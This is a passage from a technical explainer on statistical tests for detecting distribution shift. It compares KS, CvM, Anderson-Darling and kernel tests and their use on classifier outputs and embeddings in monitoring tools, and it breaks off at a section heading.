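*Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 100 pairs of distributions, with 500 values per sample and 1,000 simulated datasets per pair. In 80 pairs, the distributions differ in only one of mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are). The other 20 pairs differ in several of these. Rolke generally set the size of each difference so that the best test would detect it about 80% of the time. The table gives each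 test's average power in percent at the 0.05 level. The last column is for a test by Zhang that uses likelihood ratios and gives the tails a lot of weight.

| What differs | KS | CvM | Anderson-Darling | Kuiper | Zhang's Z_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52 | 58 | 68 | 35 | 78 |
| Variance | 17 | 18 | 34 | 40 | 80 |
| Skewness | 28 | 25 | 36 | 61 | 69 |
| Kurtosis | 19 | 15 | 24 | 44 | 72 |
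| Several properties | 41 | 43 | 53 | 56 | 66 |
| All pairs | 31 | 32 | 43 | 47 | 73 |

Whether to use KS or CvM at all matters more here than which one. Rolke built most of these pairs to be difficult, and real shifts seldom change the variance without changing the mean, skewness or kurtosis at all. But even in the 20 more ordinary pairs, both tests fell well behind. The rankings hardly changed when Rolke repeated the comparison at other significance levels and sample sizes.

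### Tails

In another of Linden's simulations, values near the 5th and 95th percentiles moved outwards by up to five standard deviations. With 4,000 values in total, the Anderson-Darling test detected the change 91% of the time, the KS test 14% and the CvM test 7%.

Finner and Gontscharuk (2018), in *Two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type tests revisited*, explain such differences through local levels. The local level at a point is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the gap there is large enough on its own to raise an alarm. For the shop's KS test, it is about 0.7% at the median and less than one in a trillion at the 1st percentile. About 30 of the day's messages normally fall below the 1st percentile. That count typically varies by only five or six, but it would have to reach about 115 for the gap there to cross the threshold.

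Finner and Gontscharuk construct two-sample tests with roughly equal local levels everywhere. For large samples, these tests behave like higher criticism, a one-sample method that divides each gap by its standard deviation and takes the largest result. The relevant sample size is the smaller of the two, which is 3,000 for the shop.

The Berk-Jones test, in its original form, compares one sample with a known distribution. At each point, it calculates how much more likely the observed share of values below that point would be if the true share equaled the observed share than if it equaled the share predicted by the known distribution. The test statistic is the largest of these likelihood ratios, on a logarithmic scale. Rolke notes that the test is closely related to another of Zhang's tests, Z_K, which has a two-sample version.

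For example, a threshold just below the 30 extreme messages has none of the 10,000 reference messages above it and 30 of the 3,000 new ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about e⁴⁴. The Anderson-Darling statistic would average about 2.3, slightly below its 5% critical value of 2.49, so that test would often miss the extreme messages. The CvM statistic would average 0.24, far below its critical value of 0.461.

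In *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013), Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman argue that Anderson-Darling and higher criticism still handle the extreme tails poorly. They prove that the Berk-Jones statistics are asymptotically optimal for detecting a wide range of rare, weak mixtures, in which a small fraction of values has moved slightly. *Higher criticism* (2014) reports numerical examples in which Berk-Jones statistics have more power than higher criticism against sparse mixtures over a broad range of sample sizes. Both papers compare a single sample with a known distribution, but a monitor has to estimate the tail of the normal inputs from its reference sample.

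### Narrow bumps

Suppose customers start copying a complaint template from a website, and a tenth of the day's messages now have almost the same value, near the old median. Just below that value, F is about 0.5 and N is still 0, so the gap is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Just above it, N is 1 and the gap is −0.05. The KS distance is half what it would be if the same messages lay outside the old range, so the guide gives about 1,500 inputs per sample instead of 370. The Kuiper test adds the sizes of the two gaps to get 0.1, so it needs only about 610 inputs per sample, even though its threshold is higher, with 1.747 in place of 1.358.

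Rolke tested a similar case, a uniform distribution with a narrow bump in the middle, by comparing one sample with the known uniform distribution. Kuiper's test had a power of 81%, KS 44%, CvM 30% and Anderson-Darling 28%. Zhang's Z_C, the strongest test in the table above, had the lowest power of all the tests at 18%, because a bump in the middle hardly changes the tails.

The KS test does better than CvM here because the gap is concentrated around one value. It had a larger advantage in Linden's third simulation, which moved values near the 25th percentile down and values near the 75th up by at most 0.6 standard deviations. With 2,000 values in total, the KS test detected the change 84% of the time, Anderson-Darling 45% and CvM 32%. The order was the same when Linden (2026) split the reference group into two in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling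 Tests*. The order changed in a variant of the two-group study that estimated the weights from the data, where Anderson-Darling detected the change 78% of the time and KS 64%.

### Why no test is strong against every change

Every test in these studies is weak somewhere, and Janssen proved that this is unavoidable. To follow the result, replace each value by its percentile in the reference distribution, written as a number u between 0 and 1. Reference inputs are then spread evenly, and a shift is a pattern of regions where new inputs have become denser or sparser. Consider windows with density

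$$1 + 0.2\cos(\pi j u), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

For j = 1, inputs are 20% denser at the bottom of the range and 20% sparser at the top. For j = 10, the density rises and falls five times across the range. These patterns are orthogonal (the product of any two averages to zero), so each is a separate direction in which a distribution can change.

A test designed for one particular pattern has a 50% chance of detecting it with about 380 inputs per sample, whichever pattern it is. The KS test needs more inputs for finer patterns, which have larger j. Dense and sparse regions cancel out in the cumulative curve, so the true KS distance is 0.2/(πj). The guide gives 910 inputs for j = 1 and 91,000 for j = 10. The weight the CvM test gives a pattern also falls rapidly as the pattern gets finer.

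Janssen's theorem limits how evenly any test can spread its power. Let α be the significance level and $\beta_i$ the test's power against a shift of size K in the i-th of a set of orthogonal directions. Then, for large samples,

$$\sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha)^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\bigl(e^{K^2}-1\bigr).$$

K measures how detectable the shift is. At K = 2, a test designed for the shift's direction has 52% power at the 0.05 level. The right-hand side is then about 2.55, so no test can reach 50% power in more than 12 directions. A test that divided its power equally among 1,000 directions could have at most about 10% power in each.

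More data does not remove the limit. Any one shift becomes easier to detect as the samples grow, which is why the KS test can be consistent. But finer and smaller shifts then become barely detectable by tests designed for them, and the same bound applies to those shifts. Janssen, in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, later showed that even the best achievable average power over many directions flattens out as the number of directions grows.

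According to Janssen, the KS test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts of the median. He advises statisticians to learn which changes each test in their software detects best, and to choose a test based on the changes they expect. A team that doesn't know what to expect can combine several tests, but must then correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. Rolke searched for the smallest set that always included a test with at least 90% of the best test's power, and found that four tests were enough for all 100 pairs. One such set is Z_C, Anderson-Darling, Epps-Singleton and HHG. The Epps-Singleton test compares averages of sines and cosines of the data, and the HHG test compares counts over many ways of cutting the range into intervals. CvM can replace Anderson-Darling. None of the six four-test sets that Rolke found includes the KS test.

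## Testing in the latent space of a model

To apply the KS or CvM test to embeddings, monitors usually test every coordinate separately and correct for the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues compared many versions of this procedure, and several monitoring libraries now include it.

### The procedure step by step

1. The team chooses an encoder, a fixed function that turns each input into K numbers. The shop could use its classifier's embedding, or the probabilities that the classifier assigns to, say, ten message categories.
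2. A program encodes the reference inputs once and stores the results.
3. Every evening, it encodes the current window with the same encoder.
4. For each coordinate, it runs a two-sample test, usually KS, on the stored values and the new ones. This gives K p-values.
5. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a/K, where a is the false-alarm probability the team accepts for the whole procedure.

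The threshold a/K is the Bonferroni correction. If nothing has changed, each p-value has a probability of at most a/K of falling below a/K, so the probability that at least one does is at most K × a/K = a. This holds regardless of how the coordinates depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it. For the shop's 768 coordinates, the correction raises the threshold for the KS distance from 0.028 to 0.047. With ten category probabilities, the threshold would be 0.036.

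The limit on false alarms holds for any encoder, because if two samples of inputs come from the same distribution, their encodings do too. A poor encoder only reduces the test's power to detect a shift.

However, the team should not fit the encoder to the reference sample. Networks tend to give more confident outputs on their training examples than on new inputs, so the two samples could differ even without a shift. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their encoders to training images and used separate images as the reference. The shop's March messages are a suitable reference because the staff used them to check the classifier, not to train it.

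### Types of encoder

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most and describes each input by its position along those directions. A random projection needs no fitting, because each new coordinate is a randomly weighted sum of the original numbers. In the sparse version, most of the weights are zero.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses an input and one that reconstructs it. The team trains both to make the reconstruction accurate, then keeps only the network that compresses. Some monitors use an untrained autoencoder, whose random weights make it a kind of nonlinear random projection.

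A team that already runs a classifier can use its softmax outputs (the probabilities it assigns to the categories), only the most probable category, or the activations of an inner layer, as the shop does with its embedding.

### Why a classifier's outputs can be enough

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed that predicted categories are enough to detect an important kind of dataset shift called label shift, even though reducing a message to its predicted category discards nearly everything in it. In a label shift, the proportions of the categories change while the inputs within each category keep the same distribution. The paper's example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its effects on a chest X-ray stay the same.

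Let p be the reference distribution, q the new one, y the true category and ŷ the predicted one. Under a label shift, the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each category, so

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\,q(y).$$

Suppose the shop's classifier labels 90% of delivery messages and 2% of all other messages as deliveries. When 5% of messages are really about deliveries, it labels 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% of messages as deliveries. When a strike raises the true share to 15%, the predicted share rises to 15.2%. The shop can also work backwards from a predicted share of 15.2% to estimate the true share as (0.152 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 15%, without labelling any new messages. This would fail only if the two rates were equal, because the predictions would then carry no information about the true category.

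With more categories, these rates form a table called the confusion matrix, and the calculation works if the matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues call the resulting method black box shift detection. They prove that the distribution of predicted categories changes if and only if the distribution of true categories does, even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased. Besides an invertible matrix, the proof requires that the distribution of inputs within each category stays the same and that the reference data include every category in the new data.

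The team can use labelled data to check whether the matrix is invertible. It isn't if the classifier never predicts some rare category, or if it treats two categories identically, since one could then become more common and the other less common without affecting the predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes this "hard" matrix, based on the most probable category, from a "soft" one based on the probabilities. The soft matrix can be invertible even when the rare category is never the most probable, which is one reason to test softmax outputs.

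The assumption that inputs within each category stay the same is harder to defend. During a strike, customers who complain about late deliveries may start to mention the strike. An alarm would still be evidence that the inputs had changed, because the outputs of a fixed classifier can't change in distribution unless its inputs do. But the estimate of 15% could be wrong, and the absence of an alarm would no longer show that the proportions were stable. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the reference sample to match the estimated proportions and comparing it with the new inputs. Any difference beyond statistical error suggests that the inputs within some category have changed.

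Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from one of two samples and ran a KS test on the outputs of a small network. When they removed half of the fives, the KS test had more power than a leading multivariate test on the raw images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels, which no monitor would have. Training the network for longer increased the KS test's power.

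### The Failing Loudly experiments

Rabanser and colleagues then asked how well such outputs reveal other kinds of shift. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and simulated ten shifts:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotations, translations and zooms at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier fail
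- removal of images from one class
- removal of images from one class combined with medium-strength rotations, translations and zooms
- images from one class only, again with medium-strength rotations, translations and zooms

The experiments varied the proportion of affected images (10%, 50% or 100%), used windows of 10 to 10,000 images, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The softmax outputs had ten dimensions and the other reduced representations had 32, compared with 784 or 3,072 for the raw images.

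They also tried a kernel test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses all the coordinates at once. It relies on a function k(x, x′) that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones, and computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref, new}},$$

where each term is an average over pairs of inputs. If both samples come from the same distribution, pairs within a sample are no more alike on average than pairs across samples, so the result is close to zero. Random shuffling gives the p-value. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, Rabanser and colleagues ran this test only on windows of up to 1,000 images.

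The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each combination detected at the 0.05 level.

| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | Kernel, 100 | Kernel, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| Principal components | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random projection | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
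| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Softmax outputs | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |

Softmax outputs with KS tests did best overall, although an untrained autoencoder nearly matched them at 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with such a strict correction performed about as well as the kernel test. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the detection rates of three of the methods with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points.

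Keeping only the most probable category was much worse. A chi-squared test on the category counts detected 22% of shifts with 100 images and 46% with 1,000. Noise or rotation can lower the classifier's confidence without changing its prediction, and the counts don't include confidence. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and tested whether it did better than chance. This detected 21% of shifts with 100 images, half of which were used to train the classifier, and 51% with 1,000.

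Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the shift. With 10,000 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected the strongest noise in every run but the weakest noise in only 10% of runs.

Removing images from one class is a pure label shift, yet the same method detected it in just 40% of runs with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The size of the shift explains these rates. The class makes up a tenth of the images, so even with a perfect classifier, removing all of it changes the distribution of outputs by a KS distance of only 0.1. Removing half of the class changes it by 0.047, and removing a tenth by 0.009. By the rough guide to sample size, with a threshold adjusted for ten tests, detecting these shifts takes about 600, 2,700 and 72,000 images per sample. A window of 1,000 should therefore reveal one of the three cases and a window of 10,000 two of them, which is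 close to the recorded rates.

The next table shows the detection rate, averaged over all ten shifts, for different proportions of affected images. The figures are percentages for KS tests on softmax outputs.

| Images affected | 50 images | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 25 | 28 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 52 | 53 | 60 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% | 61 | 64 | 70 | 84 | 86 |

The table fits the rule that the number of inputs needed to detect a shift grows as 1/e², where e is the fraction of inputs affected. A shift that affects a tenth of the images should need 100 times as many images as one that affects all of them, and the detection rates are 66% with 10,000 images and 64% with 100. A shift that affects half should need four times as many, and the rates are 60% with 200 images and 61% with 50. The fit is worse for windows of only 10 images.

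Rabanser and colleagues also ran the procedure without simulating a shift, and it detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test comparing the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 0.00006. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier.

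### Shifts that an encoder hides

An encoder can give many different inputs the same representation. Suppose complaints about faulty kettles are replaced by complaints about faulty lamps, and the classifier assigns both the same probabilities. The distribution of its outputs stays the same, so no test on those outputs can detect the change, however many messages arrive. Similarly, projecting a 784-pixel image onto 32 principal components leaves 752 directions in which the image can change without affecting its representation.

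Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but expect them to be extremely rare when nobody is trying to cause them. Their method offers no protection against an adversary.

An ordinary shift such as blurring can be almost undetectable in a classifier's outputs. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) blurred half of the MNIST images in windows of 100. At the strongest of six blur levels, KS tests on softmax outputs detected the shift only 5% of the time, while tests based on an inner layer detected it 92% of the time.

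Arnal and colleagues multiply the weight of each connection in an inner layer by the value that arrives through it. They average these products over the training images of each class, then describe a new image by its distance from each of the ten averages. Across several datasets and shifts, tests on these distances had an average power of 41% with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for tests on softmax outputs. The gain comes from the representation, since both methods give ten numbers per image and use the same tests and correction. The average power depends on the mixture of shifts, which they chose to range from nearly undetectable to obvious.

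The choice of layer also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the layer nearest the output reached 45%, slightly below the 46% for softmax outputs, while a layer two steps further back reached 54%. Arnal and colleagues found no improvement for label shifts, where the outputs already summarize what the network has computed about category. A team that mainly expects the mix of categories to change can therefore use the outputs, but one that expects the inputs' appearance to change has good reason to test an inner layer.

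The evidence from outside image classification is weaker. In *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025) used Bluetooth signal strengths recorded by 25 devices in a park in winter and spring. They trained a small network on the original data. Their score for new data combined KS results with the population stability index, a measure of difference between two distributions, using both the raw signals and the network's learned features. The score identified nine of ten shifted datasets, with one false alarm among 20 unshifted ones. The best of ten standard methods on raw data, a CvM test, identified eight but raised ten false alarms. A correctly calibrated test at the 0.05 level would raise about one false alarm, so the score's advantage may be due largely to a badly calibrated baseline rather than better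 features.

### What current software does

The Python library Alibi Detect follows Rabanser and colleagues closely. According to Seldon's documentation page *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, its KS detector tests each coordinate separately and then corrects for multiple testing. Users can choose a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false positive, or a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected proportion of positives that are false. The library includes untrained autoencoders and softmax outputs as encoders. It can keep the reference sample fixed or update it with recent inputs.

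For text, Seldon describes running the tests on embeddings from a pretrained language model. It cautions that this no longer strictly tests P(X), because the embeddings also depend on how the model was trained. Another library, DataEval, has a similar KS detector that accepts embeddings and applies the Bonferroni correction by default.

A third library, Evidently, uses KS tests by default only when the reference sample has at most 1,000 rows. In that case, it tests each numerical column with more than five distinct values at the 0.05 level. For larger reference samples it switches to distance measures with a fixed threshold of 0.1, so the shop, with 10,000 reference messages, would have to request a KS test explicitly. Users can also choose to flag a whole dataset when, for example, half of its columns have changed. A shift confined to ten of 768 coordinates would never trigger that rule,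 but could easily trigger one based on the smallest p-value.

For raw text, Evidently trains a classifier to distinguish current messages from reference ones. With more than 1,000 observations, it reports drift if the classifier's ROC AUC exceeds 0.55. The ROC AUC is the probability that a random current message scores higher than a random reference message, counting ties as half. If a strike raises the share of delivery messages from 5% to 15% and changes nothing else, the best possible classifier reaches an AUC of 0.5 + (0.15 − 0.05)/2 = 0.55. The strike would therefore not raise an alarm, even though the increase is about 25 times the usual daily fluctuation. Unlike a p-value, the AUC measures the size of a difference rather than how easily chance could produce it.

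Evidently's *Embeddings drift* lists this kind of classifier as the default for embeddings, with MMD, distance measures and the share of changed coordinates as alternatives. It notes that these methods are not yet available in the library's new version.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) states that industrial tools for monitoring language models have converged on KS tests for continuous metrics and the population stability index for discrete ones. Neither Evidently's defaults for large samples nor Naveed and colleagues' review of monitoring practice fits this description.

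### Structured descriptions instead of embeddings

The shop's staff can learn little about what has changed from an alarm on coordinate 417 of an embedding. They could read the day's messages, but some companies' privacy rules forbid this. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system, ProxyDrift, that avoids both problems. It monitors queries to a language-model assistant in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users.

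ProxyDrift describes each query along 21 dimensions. A language model assigns labels for 17 of them, such as the user's intent, the formality of the query and its subject. Software measures the other four, which include length and language, directly. Only these descriptions leave the production environment, and a program turns them into counts every day. A change in the counts is easy to interpret, for example as a rise in requests for spreadsheets. But ProxyDrift can't detect a change that affects none of the 21 dimensions.

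Levit and colleagues compare production queries with the set of queries that engineers use to evaluate the assistant. For each dimension, they compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions of labels, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no labels in common. They then shuffle the evaluation set's proportions among the labels 50,000 times and record the average distance. If d is the real distance and $\bar d$ this average, the alignment score is

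$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\bar d}\right).$$

For example, a distance of 0.1 with a shuffled average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average in which experts set the importance of each dimension and overlapping dimensions count for less.

ProxyDrift shuffles proportions between labels. It isn't a two-sample test, because it doesn't shuffle queries between samples to measure the effect of chance, as a permutation test does. Its score therefore has no p-value or false-alarm rate. That is reasonable with very large samples, where even trivial differences are statistically significant, but with only 50 queries a low score could easily be due to chance.

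Levit and colleagues applied the score to a week of requests for Excel documents in April 2026. The engineers' existing hand-made evaluation set scored only 0.284, while a synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptions, sampled to match production, scored 0.917. A language model graded the assistant's work and gave it an average accuracy of 4.29 out of 5 on the existing set but 3.71 on the synthetic one, which suggests that the existing set had made the assistant look better than it was.

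A simpler synthetic set, with each dimension sampled independently, scored 0.897. Independent sampling often produces implausible combinations, such as legal documents in a casual tone, but the score hardly reflects them because it compares one dimension at a time. Per-coordinate KS tests likewise cannot detect a shift that changes the relationships between coordinates but not the distribution of each coordinate.

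## Why the tests lose power in high-dimensional embeddings

Per-coordinate testing compares only each coordinate's own (marginal) distribution, so it misses changes in how the coordinates depend on each other. Tests that use all the coordinates together can detect some of these changes, but they need more computation and also lose power as the number of coordinates grows.

### Changes in how coordinates vary together

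Suppose 5% of the shop's messages are about deliveries and 10% are angry, and in March anger is unrelated to the topic. On an average day, 150 messages are about deliveries, 300 are angry and 15 are both. Then a new courier starts leaving parcels in the rain. Now all 150 delivery messages are angry, but other customers have calmed down, so the total is still 300. If one coordinate of the embedding tracks deliveries and another tracks anger, neither marginal distribution has changed, so per-coordinate KS and CvM tests cannot detect the shift, however many messages the shop collects.

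The same thing happens with continuous values. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two coordinates with standard normal distributions, and let their correlation ρ rise from 0 to 0.9. Each coordinate still has a standard normal distribution, but their normalised sum has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \frac{1+1+2\rho}{2} = 1+\rho,$$

which rises from 1 to 1.9. The variance of the normalised difference falls from 1 to 0.1. By the rough guide to sample size, a KS test needs about 620 inputs per sample to detect the change in the sum, and only about 60 to detect the change in the difference. On $X_1$ and $X_2$ themselves, it raises alarms no more often than its permitted false-alarm rate.

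Hinder and colleagues compared detectors on simulated streams of this kind. Each stream had two coordinates that changed suddenly and, by default, three that contained only noise. In one dataset, a uniform square of points moved diagonally, which changed both marginal distributions. In another, the covariance of two normal coordinates changed sign, and in a third, a pair of overlapping squares turned by 90 degrees. The last two changes affected only the relationship between the coordinates. Each two-sample test split a window of 150 or 250 inputs in half and compared the halves, with 500 runs per setting. Per-coordinate KS tests did little better than chance on both datasets where only the relationship changed. Kernel-based tests performed much more evenly across all three datasets.

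A team could keep the KS test and apply it to the sum and difference of every pair of standardised coordinates. That means 589,056 tests for 768 coordinates, but the corrected threshold rises slowly with the number of tests, so detecting the correlated pair above would still take only about 270 inputs per sample. Relationships among three coordinates are harder to cover, because there are 75 million triples.

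### Small shifts spread over many coordinates

The Bonferroni correction costs less power than its reputation suggests. The number of inputs that a KS test needs is proportional to ln(2/a), where a is the significance level. Dividing a by 768 therefore multiplies the requirement by

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 768/0.05)}{\ln(2/0.05)} = \frac{10.33}{3.69} \approx 2.8.$$

With ten times as many coordinates, the factor would still be only 3.4. If a shift affects just one coordinate, the shop can make up for the correction by collecting messages for three days instead of one.

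Dilution is a bigger problem. Suppose the 768 coordinates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of the whole cloud of points moves by a distance of 1. If the team knew the direction of the movement, it could reduce each vector to its position along that direction. The shift would then be one standard deviation, which corresponds to a KS distance of 0.383. If the movement is instead spread evenly over the coordinates, each one shifts by only $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$ standard deviations, with a KS distance of 0.0144. The guide gives

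$$\frac{3.69}{0.383^2} \approx 25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10.33}{0.0144^2} \approx 50{,}000$$

inputs per sample, the first along the right direction and the second for per-coordinate tests with the correction.

At 50,000 inputs per sample, the true gap in each coordinate reaches the threshold. An alarm requires fewer, because random variation can push the observed gap over the threshold in any of the 768 coordinates, and one is enough. If the coordinates are independent, a 0.09% chance in each gives an even chance of an alarm, which requires fewer than 2,000 inputs per sample. Coordinates of real embeddings are usually correlated, and the more they duplicate one another, the closer the requirement comes to 50,000. Even 2,000 is 80 times the number needed when testing along the right direction.

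Adding up the evidence from all coordinates works better for such shifts than waiting for one coordinate to stand out. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares tests for checking simulated data in the sciences, describes a mean KS test that averages the KS statistic over the coordinates. For shifts of the mean, the calculation is easiest with the squared distance between the two samples' average vectors. With n inputs per sample and d independent coordinates, this has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2d}/n$ when nothing has changed, and a unit shift raises its expected value by 1. An alarm at the 0.05 level requires an excess of 1.645 standard deviations, so the test has an even chance of detecting the shift at

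$$n = 1.645 \times 2\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 130.$$

For a test that sums over coordinates, the number of inputs needed per sample grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, because every coordinate adds noise whether or not it has shifted. If the whole unit shift happens in a single coordinate, the summed test still needs 130 inputs per sample, while per-coordinate KS tests need only about 70.

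### The choice of axes

Applying the same rotation to all the embeddings can turn a unit shift in one coordinate into a unit shift spread over 768 coordinates. This leaves every distance between messages unchanged, and an engineer could adjust the classifier's last layer to give exactly the same predictions. Yet the rotation could raise the sample size that the guide requires for per-coordinate KS tests from 70 to 50,000.

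Rotation can also make a shift detectable. In the example with correlation 0.9, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are the sum and difference of the original two. Two KS tests with a Bonferroni correction then need about 70 inputs per sample to detect a change that they could not detect at all before.

One way to choose axes is to use principal components, which are uncorrelated in the reference sample, so a new correlation between two of the original coordinates may appear as a change in the variance of one component. But the reference sample determines these axes, and a shift may not align with them. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared detectors on seven public datasets with 3 to 64 measurements per input, mixing anomalies into windows of up to 500 inputs. When 10% of a window was anomalous, the largest KS distance along any principal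 component separated altered windows from clean ones with scores of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. A kernel test scored 0.93 to 1.00. At these moderate dimensions, KS tests on suitable axes performed nearly as well as a multivariate test.

Random directions don't favour any axes, but they shrink shifts. In 768 dimensions, a typical random direction captures only 0.036 of a unit shift, and the best of 32 captures about 0.083. According to the guide, detecting a shift of that size takes about 6,500 inputs per sample. Hinder and colleagues report that KS tests on random projections do not perform well in practice.

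### Irrelevant coordinates

With more coordinates, small p-values become more common by chance. Hinder and colleagues measured this by adding coordinates whose distribution never changed to samples of 250 inputs. The smallest KS p-value stayed about the same for streams with a shift but fell for streams without one, so the two became harder to tell apart.

The Bonferroni correction deals with small p-values that arise by chance, but not with differences that are real and unimportant. If a new version of the shop's app adds "Sent from my phone" to every message, and one coordinate responds to that line, the test will correctly report a difference every evening, and the team may then miss the strike.

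Pullu and colleagues ran into this problem at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They compared per-coordinate KS tests with projection and kernel tests on artificial streams, the image experiments from *Failing Loudly*, and one of the company's tables.

In all five families of artificial streams, the input distribution stays fixed while the labelling rule changes. The tests received each input and its label as one vector. Comparing the first half of each stream with the second, the kernel and projection tests detected every change. Per-coordinate KS tests detected every change in three families and none in the other two, SINE and MIXED. In a second experiment, with windows of 5,000 inputs moving along the stream, their p-value stayed near 1 throughout the SINE streams. A likely reason is that they test each coordinate separately and so miss changes in the dependence between coordinates,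 but Pullu and colleagues caution that the successful tests may have responded to a change in label frequencies. Separating the two explanations would take further runs with inputs alone, labels alone and shuffled labels.

On the image experiments, their detection rates were close to the original ones overall, but with 1,000 images their rate for KS tests on random projections was 14 percentage points lower than the original, and they could not fully explain why. When they removed images of one class, a kernel test on raw pixels detected the change in 60% of cases for handwritten digits and 27% for colour photographs. Neither KS method exceeded 27% for the digits or 13% for the photographs. For adversarial changes to the photographs, the kernel test detected 7% and neither KS method detected any.

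The company's table has 137.5 million rows and supplies a live recommendation system. Of its 158 single-number columns, 148 contained only zeros. Pullu and colleagues kept the other ten and, because the table had no real outcome, added their own label. The label initially recorded whether a collection of products had any visual similarity to the product it was built around. Partway through the stream, they shifted the rule towards textual similarity. This changed 5% to 10% of all labels in four strong scenarios and less than 0.6% in four weak ones. They divided the stream into 50 buckets and compared each with a fixed reference. The results table gives averages over all eight scenarios, and its second-to-last column shows the correlation between the test statistic and the true size of the shift.

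| Test | Alarms on shifted buckets (%) | Alarms on unshifted buckets (%) | Correlation with true shift | Seconds per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate KS | 100 | 100 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| KS on random projections | 100 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Exact kernel test | 100 | 98.4 | −0.02 | 36.2 |
| Approximate kernel test | 40.2 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48.2 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 5.5 |

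The sliced Wasserstein distance measures the difference between two distributions along random directions and averages the results. The approximate kernel test raised alarms on 80.4% of shifted buckets in the strong scenarios, where its correlation with the true shift was 0.94, but it detected nothing in the weak scenarios.

Per-coordinate KS tests raised an alarm at every position because of two columns of identification numbers, one with 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. The KS distance on these columns was about 0.20 whether or not the label had shifted. The shift produced a distance of about 0.06 on the label, which would have raised an alarm on its own, since the threshold for these sample sizes and 11 tests is about 0.021. A higher threshold would not have helped because the largest of the 11 distances always came from an identifier. A kernel statistic combines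 the coordinates, so it can still detect a shift in the label despite a constant difference in other coordinates.

The identifiers may have differed only because of how Pullu and colleagues drew the samples. They took the first 10,000 rows of a reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each bucket. They say they can't tell whether the number of distinct values or the unequal sampling caused the difference, and suggest matching the sampling or removing the identifiers as a safeguard. They had deliberately kept the identifiers because real monitoring tables often contain them.

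The comparison has other limitations. Each scenario had a single run on a single table, with a constructed label whose overall frequency also changed. The approximate kernel test used 100,000 reference rows and complete buckets of about 2.75 million rows, far more data than the KS tests used. It was also the only test whose threshold came from unshifted buckets, and some of those buckets then counted towards its false-alarm rate. The exact kernel test failed almost as badly as the KS tests. Pullu and colleagues suspect a problem with its settings, but it may have detected the same difference in the identifiers.

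The data had only 11 columns, so this was not a high-dimensional problem. The result is a reason to watch for coordinates that differ for uninteresting reasons, which an embedding can also contain. It is weaker evidence that kernel tests are better.

### Kernel tests in high dimensions

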